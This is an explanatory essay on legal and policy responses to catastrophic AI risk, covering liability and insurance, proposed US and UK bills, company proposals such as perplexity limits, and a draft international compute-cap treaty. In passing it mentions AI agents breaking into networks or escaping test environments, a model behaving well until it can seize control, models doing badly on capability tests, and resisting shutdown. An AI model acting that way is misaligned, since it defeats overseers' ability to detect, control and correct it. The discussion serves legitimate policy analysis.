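Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. More than a billion people use AI, but very few companies train frontier models, so the result may depend on which activity a court considers.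 Congress could settle the question by statute. A draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models.

Critics of strict liability worry that it would discourage useful work. Developers receive only part of the benefit from a new medicine or a better weather forecast, so requiring them to pay for all the harm could make a worthwhile project unprofitable. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would also still have to prove causation. If a terrorist used a model to design a pathogen, investigators would have to trace the design to that model, and the developer would argue that the terrorist alone was responsible.

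### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to train a model that has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Liability therefore provides only a tenth of the deterrent it should. A company that cared only about money would refuse to spend $30 billion on a precaution that removed the danger, even though society would be better off if it did. Strict liability doesn't help, because this calculation already assumes that the company would lose in court.

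Smaller companies have even less to lose. For the same risk, a start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected loss of $10 million, one ten-thousandth of the expected harm. Damages would not deter a company from risking human extinction, since no claimants or courts would be left. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a reason for caution, but they may accept the risk if they expect to become very rich or think a rival would build the system anyway.

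### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when a company's AI causes a smaller accident, courts could add punitive damages, a payment beyond compensation, to reflect the much larger disaster the company risked. Courts now generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that requirement in these cases. Awards would be largest where preventing the accident would also have done the most to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

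In the example above, the missing deterrent is $90 billion. Suppose the same model has a 20% chance of first causing a $100 million accident that reveals the larger danger. Punitive damages of $450 billion after that accident would provide the missing deterrent, because 20% of $450 billion is $90 billion. The company could pay these damages, and would have to consider them before training the model.

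The US Supreme Court has made awards of that size very difficult. It held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A punitive award of $900 million, nine times the $100 million in compensation, would add only $180 million to the company's expected loss, or 0.2% of what is missing. In 1993 the court upheld a $10 million punitive award where the actual damages were $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. Since 2007, however, it has forbidden juries to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's proposal depends on counting the danger to everyone.

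Juries would also have to estimate probabilities that experts disagree about widely. If a life is worth $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then justify a charge of $80 billion, and a one-in-10,000 chance would justify $8 trillion. The proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first, because no court will be able to impose the charge if the first serious failure is the catastrophe itself.

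### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. They would pay premiums in advance, and so pay for the risk even if no accident happened. Insurers would have their own reasons to inspect a developer's safety work, and a developer that couldn't find cover would have to stop. This could be particularly useful against the start-up worth $1 billion, which otherwise has little to lose.

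No insurer can cover the largest risks. In 2025 all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital, a tenth of the damage in the example. Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic warned investors that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to insure a catastrophic AI incident. A law that required full cover would therefore work as a ban. Insurers also have no past AI catastrophes to base premiums on, and a single failure in a widely used model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

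A government could require less cover, as the United States does for nuclear power. American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount. A similar AI scheme would compensate victims of moderate accidents. But a $1 trillion company can already pay $16 billion, so the requirement would add little to its incentive to prevent accidents, and a liability cap would greatly weaken that incentive.

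### Aguirre's tiers

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who opposes building superintelligence, proposes strict liability for developers and operators of AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be highly intelligent but is neither general nor autonomous, so ordinary fault-based liability would apply. This strict liability would be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full loss from any one of the responsible companies. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases.

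The proposal would give companies a reason to sell specialised tools instead of general agents. Joint liability also makes more money available to pay damages. If three companies worth $1 trillion each were responsible for the model in the example, their combined expected loss could be $30 billion, which is still less than a third of the expected harm. The threat of prison is a useful addition because it can deter managers whose companies could never pay.

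The boundaries would be hard to draw. A chatbot that only answers questions has little autonomy, but a customer can connect the same model to other software and let it act for days. Developers might remove one property on paper and leave customers to restore it. The leading models of 2026 are already general and often work as agents, so most of them might fall into the strictest tier. The scheme would then no longer steer companies away from the most dangerous designs. Aguirre's proposal also relies on damages that no one could collect after human extinction.

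### Smaller harms with the same cause

Liability can still reduce the risk of a catastrophe if the weakness that could lead to it also causes smaller accidents. Suppose poor containment lets a company's agents break into other networks ten times a year, costing the victims $50 million each time. A company that had to pay for this damage would lose $500 million a year, so it would spend $300 million on containment that stopped the break-ins. If the same work cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it would also prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year, without any court having to estimate the chance of disaster.

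This depends on the smaller victims winning their cases. A widow is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. If that defence succeeded, it could weaken many other claims about what chatbots tell users, though it would apply less well to cases where an AI agent hacks a network.

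Lawsuits over smaller harms can help prevent a catastrophe only if both have the same cause. Claims over dangerous advice may lead a company to improve its filters and its checks on violent users, which could also help against bioterrorism. Those measures would do less to stop an agent from escaping its test environment. A model that behaved well until it could seize control would cause no earlier accidents, so liability would give its developer no warning and little reason to look for the problem.

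Lawsuits may also reveal dangers that a company has not reported to regulators, because claimants can demand internal emails and test results and question employees under oath. But companies often settle before trial and may keep the documents confidential as part of the deal.

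## What would the national laws now proposed add?

Most of the bills now proposed in the United States would let the federal government order a company to stop a dangerous AI model, which it has no power to do today. Some would also apply to models that a company is still developing or uses only internally, which existing laws barely cover. Two other bills, one American and one British, would ban superintelligence. None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and two of the strongest American proposals were only days old.

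### Emergency orders

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill sets the same casualty and damage thresholds for catastrophic risk as SB 53. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

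The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. The company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

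In the earlier example of the Californian company whose internal model can design a pathogen, the EU might need ten weeks to act and might lack the power to end internal use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order the company to switch off the model the same day the employee's warning arrived, then use the next 45 days to find out whether the warning was right. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private auditor, who could see their records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours.

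The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows the Secretary to act but doesn't require it, so a Secretary who disbelieved the warning could do nothing. It also lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.8 × 10²⁶ next year and no longer be covered, although it would be just as dangerous.

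The auditors' standard is also loose. They would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $1 trillion in expected benefits could pass despite a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion in damage, because the expected harm is only $500 billion.

The July version would also have made these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could no longer have tried the older emergency laws. It would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, transparency and incident reports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the new version leaves stronger state laws in place. The revised bill keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards.

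A narrower bill from Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to build a "kill switch". The Department of Homeland Security could order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

### Approval before release or use

An emergency order depends on somebody noticing the emergency. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require a developer to get approval before it releases an advanced model, as a drug company must before it sells a medicine. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough, rather than officials having to discover that it is dangerous. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law would make the practice harder for a later administration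 to drop. But the Californian company had no plans to release its model, so the approval requirement wouldn't affect it.

The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, could also require a minimum level of human oversight and make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

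This is the only one of the bills that would let officials slow AI progress without first finding a particular model dangerous. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, which would be September 2028 if it passed in March 2027. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but only for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Regulators need some of the 18 months to hire evaluators and write standards, but developers may release several generations of models in that time.

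### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States, and would pause the development of advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. That is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold and roughly the scale of GPT-4, a model from 2023.

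The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, for example, but the bureau opened a year later and the Senate didn't confirm a director until July 2013. An administration could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by filling them quickly and writing weak rules.

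After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, the department would also monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The threat of prison would deter people only if investigators could detect violations and managers knew what the law forbids.

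In Britain, the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel on 8 September, would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

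Since a white paper in 2023, British governments have preferred to let existing regulators supervise the uses of AI in their own fields, such as medicine and finance. That policy avoids having to define superintelligence, and it suits harms that arise from a particular use. But no existing regulator has clear responsibility for a dangerous model that a developer is still training. Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help. Parliament scheduled the second reading, the debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November.

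### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

The American sponsors' summary counts two kinds of system as superintelligence. The first shows, or could easily be modified to show, abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

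The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, because a system would only have to equal people, and only on a broad range of tasks. The summary also leaves open which people count. Suppose officials test a model on 100 tasks, from translating a contract to finding a bug in a program. The model does better than an average adult on 90 of them, better than a professional in the relevant field on 55, and better than the field's best specialist on 10. It would be illegal if the law compared it with the average adult, probably illegal if the law compared it with the professional, and clearly legal only if the law compared it with the best specialist.

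The leading models on sale in December 2026 almost certainly meet this definition if the standard is an average adult. GPT-4 arguably met it in 2023, when OpenAI reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam and done well on many school and university tests. The wording on easy modification widens the definition further, because a customer can turn a chatbot into an agent by connecting it to other software.

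The bill as introduced seems somewhat narrower. Stan describes its first definition as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also uses the word "exceeds", so a system that only equals people would no longer meet that definition. But the model in the example would still be illegal if compared with the professional, because it does better on 55 of the 100 tasks.

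The second definition is closer to the danger that worries the sponsors, but officials could not safely test directly whether a model meets it. They would have to infer this from other abilities, such as hacking and deception. "Undermining" a government also requires much less than disempowering humanity, so a model that could break into federal networks might meet the definition.

If the department applied the broad reading, it would have to supervise the destruction of products that more than a billion people use. Officials would probably choose a narrower reading, but the scope of the ban would then depend on them and could change with each administration. Courts might also refuse to enforce the criminal penalties, because the US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid.

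A compute threshold gives developers fair notice because they can count operations, but it measures how much computation went into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Congress could instead tell the department to publish a list of tests and a forbidden score for each. Developers would then have a reason to make their models do badly on those tests, and a model that recognised a test might do badly even if its developer had not trained it to.

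### Chances of becoming law

| Proposal | What the government could stop | On what evidence, and when | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Development, internal use and release | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a provisional order needs only a preliminary one | July version in committee; Trahan has published a revision |
| MONITOR Act | Release | No release without approval | Introduced 3 December |
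| SAFE AI Act | Release; also internal use and rapid growth in capabilities, through tests and limits | Government tests; emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence permanently; other advanced AI development during the pause | Whether a system meets the definition; the pause depends only on compute and starts at once | Introduced 23 September |
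| Artificial Superintelligence Bill (UK) | Development, release and operation of superintelligence | Whether a system counts as superintelligence | Introduced 8 September; government opposed |

Obernolte, a Republican, led the original FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. He hasn't formally joined Trahan's revision. Maloy is the SAFE AI Act's only Republican sponsor. American bills lapse when a Congress ends, and the current one ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

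Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help. But President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Some Republicans support regulation, and seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The Sanders-Casar bill is the least likely of the American proposals to pass, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it.

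### What AI companies and their employees propose

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools needed to slow automated AI development. They asked for the means to carry out a pause later, but not for a pause now. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, more than 1,300 people signed the letter, including chief executives and chief scientists. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that responds to the letter, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves.

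Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government authority to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The 90-day wait would matter most if AI research became very fast. If a new generation takes six months to build, the wait would extend this to about nine months. If AI systems cut the work to one month, the wait would extend it to four, and a company could complete three generations a year instead of twelve. The effect would be smaller if the company used the wait to prepare the next training run by other means. 90 days may also be too short to find a hidden flaw in a model that behaves well during tests.

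On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text.

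A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text the model hasn't seen and note the probability, p, that the model gave to each of the N words that actually came next:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose the text has three words, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of that, 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid models with a perplexity below a certain number.

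Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and developers can track it during training, before anyone uses the model. However, there is no obvious place to set the limit. People are poor at predicting the next token, and *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that even fairly small models of that time beat them. Companies would have to decide how far below human perplexity is too far, and they can't do that from perplexity alone.

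Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models can predict text equally well even if only one can run a long hacking operation, because its developer trained it further on such tasks. A developer could game the limit by making a model look less capable than it is. This may happen even without deliberate cheating, since training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

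Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. A model could then become more capable and more dangerous without its perplexity falling. CAISI would face a similar problem under the SAFE AI Act, because it can't limit the growth of capabilities without a way to measure them. The draft's alternative, limits on inputs such as computing power, would be easier to check but wouldn't cover improvements in methods.

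### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when regulation serves the companies it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than start-ups, and a licence requirement could keep new competitors out. A pause could also protect the companies that are ahead when it begins.

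Anthropic's lobbying gives the charge some support. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. This suggests that Anthropic wanted light rules for itself, whereas Sacks was worried about heavy rules for its competitors.

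The details of the FRONTIER Act count against Sacks's objection. Its requirement to hire a permanent auditor applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and no start-up is close to that. The objection is stronger against a licensing system such as MONITOR's, particularly if the regulator has to recruit its experts from the companies it licenses. In either case, companies can profit from a rule that also prevents a catastrophe, so their motives don't show whether the rule is good.

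### Work that moves abroad

A national law may also move dangerous work instead of stopping it. A company could train its next model in another country, or foreign competitors could hire its researchers and take its customers. This objection is strongest against a British ban, since Google DeepMind is based in London and Google could move the research to California.

The United States is in a better position, because most leading developers and large AI data centres are there. A company can copy a model's weights abroad in hours, but replacing its data centres would take years. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", so it would cover a company that trained a model in the Gulf and sold it to Americans. Sanders and Casar would add export controls, which could keep advanced chips out of countries that welcomed the displaced work. None of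 this would stop a foreign developer that had its own chips and didn't need American customers.

Suppose a ban stops all American developers when they are six months ahead of their foreign rivals. If the rivals continue at the same speed, the ban delays the dangerous model by six months. If they recruit the unemployed American researchers, the delay might be only four months, and the developer that builds the model first may be less careful. But the rivals may have kept up partly by copying American methods and learning from American models. If so, they would slow down without a leader to follow, and the delay could be much longer than six months.

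Supporters of each ban accept that a national law isn't enough. The Sanders-Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, and the British lawmakers asked Burnham to pursue such an agreement when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027.

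## What would a global prohibition forbid and allow?

The most detailed draft of a global prohibition would ban training new models near today's frontier but let people keep using existing ones. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has fifteen articles with notes on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction.

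Article I forbids superintelligence and any activity that would "materially advance" towards it, since nobody knows how close developers could safely get. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system for that ability, so if a developer breaks the training limits without permission, the other parties will assume that it was trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to prove only that the developer exceeded a numerical limit.

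### Limits on training

Article IV sorts new training runs by their compute:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs permission, and inspectors monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

For a run in the middle band, the developer must show its code, its data and an estimate of the compute to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the code may use only methods on an approved list. The agency can demand copies of the model during training and pause the run if it finds worrying abilities. Under Article XIII it can also test the finished model, partly to check whether the limits are still low enough. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a company could still train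 a model of that size with permission. The agency can exempt larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that are older than the agreement. The weights of many such models are already public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they can try to stop large improvements. A common rule of thumb shows how much the limit allows. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) in use, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, uses 37 billion parameters for each token:

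10²³ ÷ (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is 450 billion tokens, about 3% of the 14.8 trillion in the model's original training. A company could use them to teach the model about recent events, but not to rebuild it. But the limit applies to each run, and the draft doesn't specify whether several runs are added together. If they aren't, a developer could spread a large upgrade over several smaller runs, as long as the inspectors approved each one.

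### Why sixteen chips?

Article V would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

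The number 16 follows from the training limits. Article II rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second, or nearly 10¹⁵, when it works with 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 50% of this speed:

16 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²² ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

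A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to accidentally do something that requires permission, and someone cheating with a cluster small enough to go unregistered would need four years to exceed the main limit. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would exceed it in less than three days, so large clusters need inspectors.

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit numbers. These are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but an H100 processes them twice as fast. The draft counts either the operations a developer performs or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so nobody can lower the count by using less precise numbers.

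The limit on improving old models fits less well with the threshold for registering chips. Sixteen H100s would reach that limit, 10²³ FLOP, in about five months, or in ten weeks with 8-bit numbers. Someone could download a public model and illegally upgrade it in that time without owning enough chips to have to register them. The authors say that the chip threshold might have to fall to eight H100s, but this would only double the time. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the book had described eight as clearly safe.

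Cheats could also link several small clusters. Ten of them, working together with no loss of speed, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five months instead of the four years one would need. The draft therefore treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second or work together on the same job.

Article VI would put chip factories under supervision and normally forbid sales of AI chips to countries outside the agreement. The agreement's governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Article VII would let inspectors check what the registered chips are doing, and owners would have to switch off any chips the inspectors couldn't verify.

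### A ban below the frontier

The proposed ban's threshold is far below the compute used to train the leading models. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. There are few reliable figures for the models of 2026 because developers publish little about their compute use. Epoch also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If this growth continued, the largest run of mid-2026 would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

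| Model or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the proposed ban |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed above this level | 10²² | 0.01 |
| Proposed ban | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (August 2025) | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| Threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | 100 |
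| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |
| Largest run of mid-2026, if growth continued | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 2,500 |

Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their limit as of mid-2025. They set the limit so low mainly because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They think everyone may die if the limit is too high, whereas people would lose some useful products if it is too low. They also wanted a margin for better methods, which have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after two years, produce a model as good as one that used to take 9 × 10²⁴. Arms treaties have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the United States and other powers scrap dozens of warships.

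The authors also wanted training to stop before it produced a model that was dangerous to run. After that point, inspectors would have to police inference as well as training, which is much harder. In August 2025 the authors thought existing models probably couldn't do much to help create superintelligence. That is harder to believe now, because models have become much stronger. If the models people are still allowed to use can invent better training methods, a ban on large training runs leaves part of the danger in place.

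### Limits on research

A cap on compute alone would let models improve through better methods. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. Article VIII therefore restricts research in four areas:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
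- ways to train models across scattered sites, or to evade the compute limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient AI chips.

The Coalition Technical Body would classify this research as either controlled or banned. Scientists could do controlled research under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. A student who found a way to train chatbots with half the compute would have to report it and keep it secret. Students could still freely train a model to find tumours in X-rays, as long as the method didn't also improve general-purpose models.

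The two rules on chips are broad. Factories use some of the same processes to make phone chips and AI chips, so restricting better manufacturing could slow progress in ordinary electronics. The draft also restricts more efficient AI chips because, although they would save electricity, they would make a secret data centre harder to detect.

The proposal would not prohibit alignment research and calls for much more of it. But alignment research can be hard to separate from the research that would be prohibited. Training on human ratings of a model's answers, for example, began partly as safety research and helped turn language models into popular products. Officials would have to decide whether to allow such a method before anyone knew all its uses.

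Article IX requires each country to set up an agency to advise researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. A government could track that many people, but not the millions who know the basics. It would have to rely on most of those millions obeying the law and on the difficulty of doing important work alone.

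In the United States, a ban on publishing might also violate the First Amendment. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such restrictions are constitutional.

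### What people could still do

Most people who use AI would notice little at first. Companies could keep selling their current chatbots, and customers could keep using them for work. Companies could also build new products around existing models, since prompts and other software that leave the weights unchanged don't count as training. This would be a large exception if better software made old models much more capable, so the Coalition Technical Body would keep testing those models.

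The differences would grow over time because companies couldn't replace their chatbots with larger ones, and people would lose any benefits later models might have brought in medicine or science. Scher and colleagues accept this loss. They would still allow specialised AI for tasks such as finding drugs or modelling the climate, but some of those systems would need an exemption if training them took more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

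### Who would decide?

Article III gives control to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the Coalition Technical Body does. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If American officials came to believe training above 10²³ FLOP was dangerous and Chinese officials disagreed, the limit would drop for a month and then return to 10²⁴. The same veto would stop either country from loosening the rules on its own.

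Other countries could join and would have to obey the rules, but they could not vote, even on the amendments that Article XIV allows. The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would instead create a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no vetoes, and most decisions would need only a majority. If ten members attended, six could change a training limit over the objections of both the United States and China. Smaller countries would probably prefer that system, but the United States and China, which have the most to give up, would have much less reason to join.

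Taiwan is an especially difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections and declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Articles X to XII cover intelligence, disputes and violations. A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The other parties could use force as a last resort. Article XV sets no end date for the treaty. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

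### Introducing the ban in stages

According to the proposal, governments are unlikely to accept all of this at once, so it outlines one possible path. The United States and China would first promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check them, and the ban would take effect only in the fourth.

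In the last two stages, researchers would work on alignment and governments would work on problems such as mass unemployment, and then the world would build superintelligence safely. The Sanders-Casar bill, by contrast, would forbid superintelligence permanently. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once certain conditions are met, including that alignment researchers have had years of success and broadly agree on what works. They think this could take decades.

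A slow start makes agreement easier but conflicts with the reasons given for stopping early. If the first three stages took three years and the compute used for the largest models kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 125 times its starting level by the time the ban began. Governments could skip stages if a crisis frightened them.

### An earlier compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), published two years before this draft, also set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, but applied it to possessing and using models as well as training them. Few models were above that limit at the time. If the rule were in force today, anyone who has downloaded DeepSeek-V3 would be breaking the law, and companies would have to withdraw nearly all the leading chatbots. It would deal with existing models that turned out to be dangerous, but would disrupt users far more.

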